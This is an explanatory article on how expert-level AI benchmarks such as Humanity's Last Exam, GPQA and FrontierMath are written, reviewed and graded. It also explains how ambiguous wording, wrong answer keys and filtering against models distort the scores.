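# How expert-level AI benchmarks are built, and how ambiguous task wording can inflate scores

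## What a benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores also inform policy, regulation and decisions about which model to use. An expert-level benchmark is hard enough to distinguish the strongest models from one another and from human specialists. Its tasks might be graduate-level questions in chemistry or law, or bugs in a large program that would take a professional engineer hours to fix. The public usually sees a single percentage, which depends both on the model's ability and on how the people who built the test worded each task, decided which answer was correct, checked responses and combined the results.

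### From wording to score

Suppose a test author writes the question "How many days are there from 3 March to 10 March?" That question is the instruction. The specification is everything the model is told about what it must produce and what it may do, including any extra line such as "reply with a number only". The author also records a reference answer, which the benchmark will treat as correct. Here it is 8, because the author is thinking of an exhibition and counts both the opening and closing days. A task consists of the instruction, any files or software that go with it, and the means of checking the result.

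A grader then decides whether a response passes. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. The simplest programs use exact matching, which compares the response with the reference answer character by character. If the reference answer is "8", a response of "eight" fails unless somebody has allowed for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and found that 81.3% scored at least some tasks by exact matching and 40.7% used nothing else. Finally, a rule turns passes and failures into a score. On a test of 100 equally weighted questions, 64 passes make 64%.

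The answer "7" failed, although subtracting 3 from 10 is an ordinary way to read the question. The wording is ambiguous, meaning it has two or more reasonable readings, and the author had one in mind without writing it down. Failing the 7 is a false rejection, which means that a response fails even though it correctly reads and solves the task as worded.

The opposite error is a false acceptance, where a response passes without meeting intended success, the result the author wanted. This raises the score, while a false rejection lowers it. Suppose the programmer, to stop "8 days" from failing, lets the grader accept any response that contains an 8. Then "either 7 or 8" and "18" also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a grader that searches for the right string must also handle responses that put "not" in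 front of it or list every possible answer.

Both errors also occur in real benchmarks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a grader in the benchmark CORE-Bench that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Its score rose to 95% after researchers fixed faults of this kind and gave the model a less restrictive working set-up. Because both things changed, the increase doesn't show how much the grading faults alone had lowered the score.

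### Tasks that end in a changed file or system

The question about March is closed-ended, which means that it has one definite answer, at least in its author's mind, and a grader can check responses against a key. A growing share of testing uses practical tasks instead. An AI agent, which is a model that works through many steps using tools, receives an instruction and an environment such as a folder of files or a mock website. It has to produce a result, such as a finished file, a change to a program, or a new record in a database. In Anthropic's example of booking a flight, the agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the grader checks the database for a reservation.

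Such tasks also need a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, context and turns. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model can do better or worse with a different harness.

Comparing strings mostly doesn't work for practical tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a correct program may look nothing like the reference solution, because any number of different programs do the same job. For HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, they ran responses against an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. Unit tests are short programs that feed the code known inputs and check the outputs. SWE-bench Verified, a later benchmark built from real problem reports in public Python projects, also uses tests. A model's change passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without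 breaking any others.

Here the grader is only as good as its tests or state checks. Zhu and colleagues found an example in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. τ-bench counted an agent that returned only empty responses as successful on those tasks, even though it never looked up the rules or declined a request. That agent passed 38% of the airline set, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model at the time.

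### Four attempts, three scores

A model does not give the same response every time, so testers often run each task several times. The table shows four attempts at each of three invented tasks, including the question about March.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in March | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Chemistry question | fail | fail | pass | fail |
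| Software repair | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Suppose a model attempts three tasks four times each. It passes four of the twelve attempts and solves two of the three tasks at least once. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts, so the model's mean@4 is 33%. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, so its pass@4 is 67%. Some testers also report pass^k, which counts a task only when all k attempts succeed. The model solved no task on all four attempts, so its pass^4 is 0%.

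The number of attempts allowed per problem can greatly change a score. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues reported that their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. The second figure shows what the model can produce, but achieving it in practice requires a way to pick out a correct program from the hundred. The benchmark uses unit tests for this, which ordinary users seldom have.

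Estimates of pass@k from exactly k attempts vary a lot, so Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and calculated pass@k from those. If c of n attempts at a task pass, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. For the chemistry question, n is 4 and c is 1, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of computing 1 − 0.75² from the 25% success rate, which gives 44%, is biased.

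These measures give different results even near the top of the scale. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) wrote 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants. The five best models passed 96% to 98% of prompts on a single attempt and reached 100% when one success in four was enough. The average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and across the variants in a family.

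### Whether the score measures the ability it is named for

Even with a flawless grader, a benchmark score labeled "mathematical reasoning" is only indirect evidence of that ability, because nobody can measure it directly, as one measures height. Construct validity is how strongly a score supports claims about the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues describe a chain of four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are primary-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match.

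A benchmark score can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can calculate with large numbers. Format requirements can also distort scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a structured output format such as JSON, a notation for data, and a model that knows the answer can still get the formatting wrong. Only 53.4% of the articles included any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review covers work only up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

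One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare its scores with those on other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that two mathematics benchmarks should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with, say, geography trivia (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate equally, the mathematics tests may be measuring only a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Current models show some sign of separation between mathematics and software engineering, though the evidence is slight. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the record on the mathematics version with 170 points. On the software version it scored 164, three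 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The strongest models of late 2026 show how far a benchmark score and working ability can still drift apart. Among recent successes, Kelly and colleagues list a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and AI-assisted progress, in a form that a computer can check step by step, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do on a computer. Yet when Epoch AI tried that model, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others on real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

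In an earlier round, the two leading models scored 65% on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) offers some reasons for the gap: benchmarks tend to contain work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models towards the test. Epoch's tasks come from a single employer, so results on them are weak evidence about other jobs. Still, they include work most benchmarks leave out, such as finding the relevant context before starting.

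### MMLU and the move to expert-written tests

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The standard example is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. University students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate entrance exams.

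With four options per question, random guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, then the leading language model, scored 43.9%, and online crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at about 89.8%, using the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where exam statistics existed and an educated guess where they did not. Models seemed to have plenty of room to improve. Within about five years, leading models scored above 90%, past the estimate for experts, and a one-point difference between two of them meant very little.

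MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice version of MMLU released in 2024, offers ten options instead of four. At first it separated models more clearly, and two OpenAI models that were one point apart on MMLU were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the fifteen best models all scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, with little more than four points between first and fifteenth.

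Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how widespread this is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. If the top models are bunched together well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation, since a better model may still score clearly higher. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the gap is small relative to its standard error.

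On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 92% and 90% give a saturation index of about 0.78, which counts as high, while scores of 92% and 80% give about 0.002. By this measure, 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

That count depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that 10,000 questions count as 100, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. With all 10,000 in the formula, the gap between 92% and 90% would be about five standard errors, a clear difference. When they tested the alternative, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the categories.

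Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

MMLU's history suggests why it might help to have experts write benchmark questions. Its questions came from material anyone could find online, so a model's training data might have included them, and most were written for students or candidates for a professional licence. Once models answer nine in ten of those questions correctly, a harder test needs new ones from people whose knowledge goes beyond such exams. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, cite scores above 90% on MMLU as their reason for commissioning such questions from specialists around the world for Humanity's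 Last Exam.

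## How Humanity's Last Exam was written and filtered

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a public set of 2,500 closed-ended questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, and Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing models, collected questions in autumn 2024 and released the first version in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, biology and medicine for 11%, and computer science for 10%. The rest cover other subjects, including law, chess and classical ballet.

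The organisers kept only a small part of the questions contributors tried. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of the selection in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale AI's results page for the test, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), gives the number of public questions before corrections, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the number of candidates left after the first round of review.

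| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Logged attempts | more than 70,000 |
| Questions that passed the check against models and went to reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first round of review | about 6,000 |
| Public questions before corrections | 2,700 |
| Final public questions, April 2025 | 2,500 |

The 70,000 submissions that Scale AI reports are probably not all different questions. Phan and colleagues call them attempts, and contributors could revise a question that the models had answered correctly and try it again.

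### What contributors had to submit

Each submission contained the question, its answer, a written explanation of the solution, the subject, and the contributor's name and institution. About 24% of the final questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The others are exact-match questions, which call for a short answer such as a number or a name. Around 14% of all the final questions include an image.

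The rules required questions to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and not searchable. The instructions to reviewers, which Phan and colleagues reproduce, are more specific. A question should have one objectively correct answer that somebody already knows or can work out. Non-standard jargon needs an explanation. A question about law needs a date, such as "as of 2024", because laws change. Numerical answers should have at most two or three decimal places.

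Reviewers had to give zero to any question that asked for a proof, an explanation or a moral judgement, because a grader can't check such responses against a key. Questions whose answers anyone could find on the web also got zero, although the organisers accepted answers that appeared only in a research paper or a book. The organisers also banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

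In some of the published examples, contributors worded the question to allow only one answer. One question, about how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds, ends with "Answer with a number." A chemistry question about a three-step reaction specifies the notation the model should use to name each step.

A third example asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Bible. The answer depends on how one thinks medieval readers pronounced the text, so the contributor rules out several other readings by specifying the Tiberian tradition and naming four scholars whose work the model should follow. But the question also asks for an answer based on "the latest research", which can change after the contributor has written the answer key. Giving a year, as reviewers wanted in law questions, would have fixed this.

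Two of the rules were also in tension. Contributors could draw on their own unpublished research, which makes a question nearly impossible to look up. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes the answer hard for anyone else to confirm. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, because frontier research doesn't always supply a certain answer. If the wording doesn't tell the model to pick the most plausible option, the specification is incomplete, and an expert could reasonably reply that none of the options is right.

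To attract good questions, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and people with more accepted questions appear earlier in the list of contributors. Most accepted questions won no money, so co-authorship was the only reward for them.

To earn either reward, a contributor first had to write a question that the models failed. Models could fail a question because it was hard, even though the contributor's answer was correct, but they could also fail because that answer was wrong or the wording allowed a reading the contributor hadn't thought of. A contributor who saw every model fail could easily mistake a flawed question for a hard one.

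### The check against frontier models

Before a question could go to reviewers, the submission system tested it on several of the strongest models of the time. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Text-only questions went to those four models and to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then judged whether each response matched the contributor's answer.

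An exact-match question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model was right, because models can guess. If six models each pick at random from five options, each has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Under the exact-match rule, lucky guesses would therefore eliminate about three-quarters of such questions, however hard they were. If one model may be right, 66% of them pass.

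The organisers describe this looser rule in different ways. The appendix to Phan and colleagues gives the "all but one" version, which allows one model to answer correctly. Their main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing, and Scale AI requires them to do no better than chance. The versions agree for a five-option text question, because one correct answer from six models is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. They disagree for a five-option question with an image, because one correct answer from four models is 25%, which passes the first version but fails the other two.

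When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options. More options make a lucky guess less likely, but an added option that is arguably right makes the question ambiguous.

The automatic comparison of answers also sometimes failed to recognise a correct response, so the organisers told reviewers to check that the models had answered incorrectly. If nobody noticed such an error, a question that models could already answer would enter the test.

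### Two rounds of review

About 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. All the reviewers had a graduate degree in their field, and Scale AI recruited them through Outlier, its platform for hiring experts. In the first round, they chose questions from their own field, scored them from 0 to 5 and wrote comments for the contributor, who could then revise the question. Each question received one to three reviews. The organisers compare this process to peer review at a journal.

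The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes. They asked reviewers to check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but excused those who lacked the background or would have needed more than five minutes to solve the question. Phan and colleagues write that reviewers also did not have to verify a written rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes.

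Few people can work through a graduate-level problem in mathematics or chemistry in five minutes, so the accuracy of many answers depended largely on the people who wrote them. The scoring scale didn't make up for this, because its descriptions cover only scope, originality, difficulty and the need for revision. A reviewer who doubted an answer could only mark the question "Unsure".

The limit on review time had a practical reason. Reviewing 13,000 questions one to three times each, at three to five minutes per review, takes 650 to 3,250 hours. Having one expert spend an hour on each question would have taken 13,000 hours, and an hour might still have been too short for the hardest ones.

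For the second round, the organisers chose reviewers whose first-round reviews had been especially thorough. These reviewers saw each question with its earlier comments and scored it on a new scale from 0 to 6. They gave low scores to questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or a computer program, which the models didn't have during the test. The organisers made the final decision on each question.

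The organisers also had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of questions before release. When a student disagreed with the answer key, the student, the contributor and the organisers discussed the question until they agreed. The first sample revealed recurring problems, including open-ended questions, answers that depended on rounding, and contributors whose questions reviewers had often rejected. The organisers removed or revised other questions with the same problems, then drew a second sample. From it, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. Phan and colleagues report 300 questions in each sample, while *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports 200.

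### How the check against models concentrates faults

The number of faulty questions that reached reviewers matters because reviewers could leave so many answers unverified. The check against models raised the proportion of faulty questions, and would have done so even if every contributor had been careful and honest.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 submissions are sound and 100 are faulty because their answer key is wrong. Models solve 60% of the sound questions, so the check removes 540 and leaves 360. A model matches a wrong key only by making the same mistake as the contributor. If this happens with 5% of the faulty questions, the check removes 5 and leaves 95. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 10% to 21% (95 of the remaining 455).

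The check raised the share of faulty questions without creating any new faults, because it removed most of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones. When a model correctly answers a question whose key is wrong, the check counts the answer as a failure, just as if the question had been too difficult.

In general, let f be the share of submissions that are faulty, s the share of sound questions that models solve, and m the share of faulty questions on which they match the key. The faulty share after the check is

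f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)(1 − s)].

With f = 0.10, s = 0.60 and m = 0.05, the faulty share is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.36), or 21%. The share goes up whenever models solve sound questions more often than they reproduce mistakes (s > m). Better models raise it further because they solve more of the sound questions. The table keeps the same 1,000 submissions and changes only how many of the sound questions the models can solve.

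| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 95 | 10% |
| 30% | 630 | 95 | 13% |
| 60% | 360 | 95 | 21% |
| 90% | 90 | 95 | 51% |

In the last row, 185 of the 1,000 submissions pass, which is close to the proportion at HLE, where about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed. With a check this strict, a fairly small number of mistakes among the submissions can become a large share of what reviewers see. This doesn't show that half of the 13,000 were faulty, because the 10% starting figure is invented and some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones.

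Ambiguous questions pass the check less often than questions with a wrong key. Suppose a question has two reasonable readings, and when models could solve it, their answers follow the contributor's reading half the time. Models then match the key on 30% of such questions instead of 60%, so 70% of ambiguous questions pass, compared with 40% of sound ones and 95% of those with a wrong key. The share of ambiguous questions still grows, but by less than the share with a wrong key. However, if a wrong key repeats a popular misconception that models have learned from their training data, they will often match it and the check will remove the question.

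Human review can reverse the effect, but only if reviewers reject faulty questions at a higher rate than sound ones. If reviewers discard half of the 455 questions in the example for being dull or badly formatted, and faulty and sound questions are equally likely to be discarded, the faulty share stays at 21%. If they instead remove half of the faulty questions and keep all the sound ones, it falls to about 12%. To identify faulty questions, somebody has to work out the answers, and the five-minute limit allowed reviewers to skip that step.

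Phan and colleagues write that some questions might merely be adversarial, meaning that they stump models without testing advanced knowledge, and they give this as the reason for having two rounds of human review. The review was better suited to catching trick questions than wrong answers, because a specialist can often recognise a trick question at a glance but usually has to solve a question to know that its answer key is wrong.

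### Public corrections and private questions

After the release, Scale AI announced a "bug bounty", which paid members of the public to report major errors that reviewers had missed in a question or its answer. Typos did not count, and if several people reported the same error, only the first was paid. Participants had to use a private form, and anyone who posted a question or an error publicly lost the right to payment. The organisers checked each report and consulted the question's contributor when they thought it appropriate.

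The bounty ended on 21 March 2025. On 3 April the organisers finalised the public set at 2,500 questions, after removing those correctly reported as faulty and replacing some of them from a reserve.

They also checked again for questions that a model could answer by searching the web. They gave the test to models with search tools and picked out every question that a model got right with search and wrong without it. People then reviewed these questions and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find. Scores hardly changed, so such questions had not affected the results much.

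The organisers kept some questions private because public ones can end up in a model's training data. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably learned the public ones. Outsiders can use this comparison only if somebody publishes it, and in August 2025 Scale AI was not reporting any results on the private set. The organisers built a second private set from thousands of further submissions that arrived after the release.

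### Scores at launch and since

At launch, the best models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The table shows the scores Phan and colleagues report for models from around that time on the final 2,500 questions. The two models with an asterisk could not process images, so they answered only the text questions.

| Model | Part of the submission check? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
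| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1* | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high)* | no | 13.4% |

These scores are low partly because the organisers selected questions that models got wrong. Models sometimes missed a question at submission but got it right on a later run, which helps explain how o1 scored 8% on questions it had mostly failed. Models can also guess correctly on multiple-choice questions. Phan and colleagues chose to keep the questions that models later got right, and warned that small changes in a score close to zero are not good evidence of progress.

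The questions were hard for that whole generation of models. If the selection had only exploited particular weaknesses of the models used in the check, other models should have scored much higher, but Grok 2 did not, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored lower than o1. However, o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text questions, against 7.8% for o1, and a comparison between a model in the check and one outside it still slightly favours the one outside.

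The organisers also asked each model how confident it was in its answer. Most were very confident in wrong answers, and the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points for every model in the table. Errors in the answer key also add to this gap, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong.

Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 25.3% in August 2025, although developers of models released after HLE had access to the public questions. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and by May 2026 several had done so. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a ranking based on collected scores, then placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first, at 64.7%. It doesn't give the test conditions, such as whether the model could search the web.

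Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on many models, uses only the 2,158 text questions so that it can compare models that accept images with those that don't. Claude Fable 5 led its 2026 results with 55.5%. That score and the 64.7% come from different test conditions, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better. Both scores are also older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a model can probably now score higher than 64.7%.

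*Nature* published the paper on 28 January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. One contributor, writing in *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, was surprised to see it there with such a generic name. The organisers had also dropped their earlier description of HLE as the final academic benchmark of its kind. In the paper, they promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending. Researchers could move to it once models approached the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which faulty questions prevent further improvement. In the invented example, where 21% of the questions have a wrong answer key, a model that answered everything correctly would score 79%.

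Some testers have already moved to a smaller set called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a refined and updated version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, HLE-Diamond now makes up 10% of the company's overall index of model ability, and the company lists the original HLE as a legacy test.

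## How independent experts test whether a question is sound

The most direct way to test an answer key is to have another specialist answer the question without seeing the key, then compare the two answers. Doing this for every question is slow and expensive, and reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were allowed to skip it. GPQA's whole method, used to build a set of graduate-level science questions in 2023, is based on this test.

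### GPQA: two experts and three outsiders

David Rein and seven colleagues, most of them at New York University, wanted "Google-proof" questions, which a clever person with a search engine still could not answer. They hired people who had a PhD or were working towards one. The main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Every question went through the same steps:

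1. An expert wrote the question, the options and an explanation of the right answer.
2. Another expert in the field answered it without seeing the key, then read the explanation and sent the writer feedback.
3. The writer revised the question if it needed revising.
4. A new expert in the field answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled non-experts tried it with full access to the web, though not to AI assistants.

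Step 4 needs a new person because the expert from step 2 has already seen the answer. The non-experts were also highly educated, but in another field, so a chemist might get a physics question. They spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

GPQA's question writers earned bonuses when other experts answered correctly and when non-experts did not. A wrong answer key usually cost the writer money, because the other experts would also be marked wrong, whereas in Humanity's Last Exam it could help a contributor by making the models fail.

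The table gives the results for each group.

| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | any | 25% |
| Non-experts with web access | full collection | 34% |
| Experts | full collection | 65% |
| Experts, discounting clear mistakes they later recognised | full collection | 74% |
| Experts who took part in the validation | Diamond subset | 81.3% |
| Other PhD-level experts | Diamond subset | 69.7% |

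GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that the experts mostly got right and the non-experts mostly got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the 65% expert accuracy and 34% non-expert accuracy as results for this subset, but they are results for the larger collection. The benchmark index labindex.pages.dev lists the two sets separately and includes the 74% and 81.3% figures.

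### What agreement and disagreement reveal

In the invented example from Humanity's Last Exam, 360 sound questions and 95 with a wrong key reached the reviewers, so 21% were faulty. Suppose an expert tries all 455 without seeing the key, solves 75% of the sound questions, and makes the same mistake as the contributor on 10% of the faulty ones. The expert's answers then match the key on 270 sound questions and about 10 faulty ones, so less than 4% of the matching questions are faulty.

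The experts disagree on 90 sound questions and about 85 faulty ones, so a disputed question is almost as likely to be faulty as sound. Agreement is strong evidence that the answer key is right. Discarding every disputed question would remove a quarter of the sound ones, probably the hardest.

After answering, GPQA's experts read the question writer's explanation. If an expert then admits a mistake, such as forgetting to convert the units, that suggests the question is sound. If the expert still disagrees, the writer has something to fix. Discounting the admitted mistakes raises the experts' accuracy from 65% to 74%. The remaining 26% is not the answer key's error rate, since some experts may not have known enough to answer correctly. Not every admission is reliable either, because a tired expert may defer to a confident explanation.

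The non-experts could say little about whether an answer key was right, but their failures showed that a question needed more than general intelligence and a search engine. When experts agree with the key and non-experts don't, the question is probably both sound and hard. If both groups fail, the scores alone don't show whether the question is very hard or flawed.

Ambiguity can survive these checks. Two specialists who learned the same convention will read a question the same way and agree on the answer, even if the wording permits another reading. Multiple-choice options can also hide ambiguity. If the question about the days from 3 March to 10 March had offered 8, 12, 15 and 21, a reader who counted 7 would have noticed that 7 was missing and chosen 8. Without options, some readers would have answered 7 and others 8.

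GPQA is mostly of historical interest now. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the Diamond subset, according to Artificial Analysis, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI once estimated that about 8% of the 198 Diamond questions, or roughly 16, might be invalid, but GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven. Either fewer questions are invalid than Epoch estimated, or the model sometimes gives the expected answer to a faulty question, perhaps because these public questions were in its training data.

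### FrontierMath: unpublished problems and a program to check them

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes four requirements. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have read the solution. A program had to be able to verify the answer, which could be an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression, for example. Someone who hadn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. Finally, expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

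Questions whose answers are hard to guess are also easier to validate. Two people can agree by luck on a four-option question, but if two mathematicians separately arrive at the same twelve-digit number, they have almost certainly either both solved the problem or both made the same mistake.

Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the problems private, so outsiders can't report errors in them. But OpenAI paid for the first 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems held back for independent testing. Many contributors had not known this, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have told them more systematically.

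At launch, the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI had asked for second reviews of a random sample of problems, and the reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues called this rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks and promised to lower it.

The true figure turned out to be much higher. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a corrected version. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems.

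| | Before | Corrected | Removed | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, were no more prone to error than the rest, with 38% needing correction or removal compared with 43% in Tiers 1–3. The faulty Tier 4 problems were harder to fix, though, and seven of the 19 had to be removed.

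If 42% of the problems in the 2024 sample were already faulty, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of the faults. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. But the gap is too large to be explained by chance in the sampling. A mathematician had reviewed each problem before release, and a second mathematician had checked those in the sample.

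### How much three reviewers can miss

In theory, repeated review works very well. Suppose each reviewer misses a fault 40% of the time and the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that the next reviewer will miss the fault too. Two reviewers both miss the fault 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and three all miss it 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. Of the 95 faulty questions in the example, about 38 would survive one reviewer and about six would survive three.

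Reviewers also reject some sound questions. If each one wrongly rejects 10% of them, and a single objection removes a question, three reviewers together remove 27% of the sound questions (1 − 0.9³), or 98 of the 360 in the example. Extra reviewers therefore work best when an objection starts a discussion with the question's author, as it did for GPQA.

A more basic reason the 6.4% is too low is that some faults are much harder to see than others. Suppose one fault in five rests on an assumption that everyone in the field shares, so every reviewer misses it, and each reviewer misses the other faults 25% of the time. The average reviewer still misses 40% of all faults (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), but adding reviewers helps far less.

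| Reviewers | Faults missed if misses are independent | Faults missed if reviewers share one blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% |

With three reviewers, 20 of the 95 faulty questions pass review instead of six, and adding more reviewers from the same background would not bring that below 19.

A project that measures how often one reviewer misses a fault, then cubes that rate to predict how often three reviewers will all miss one, will nearly always underestimate the result, because some faults are easier to overlook than others. Let q be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault. Three equally able reviewers working independently all miss that fault with probability q³, so the share of all faults they miss is the average of q³. This average is larger than the cube of the average q unless every fault is equally easy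 to overlook.

Reviewers often miss the same errors because of how a project organises its reviews. If they all have five minutes, as at Humanity's Last Exam, they all miss errors that take an hour of calculation to find. If they all read the author's solution before thinking about the problem, they are likely to miss the same gap the author did. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) describes a private set of mathematics problems whose review process guards against both. Two experts who have not seen the author's solution must each solve the problem from scratch, and they also look for ambiguous or underspecified wording. They may still share the author's training, so a convention that all three take for granted can go unnoticed.

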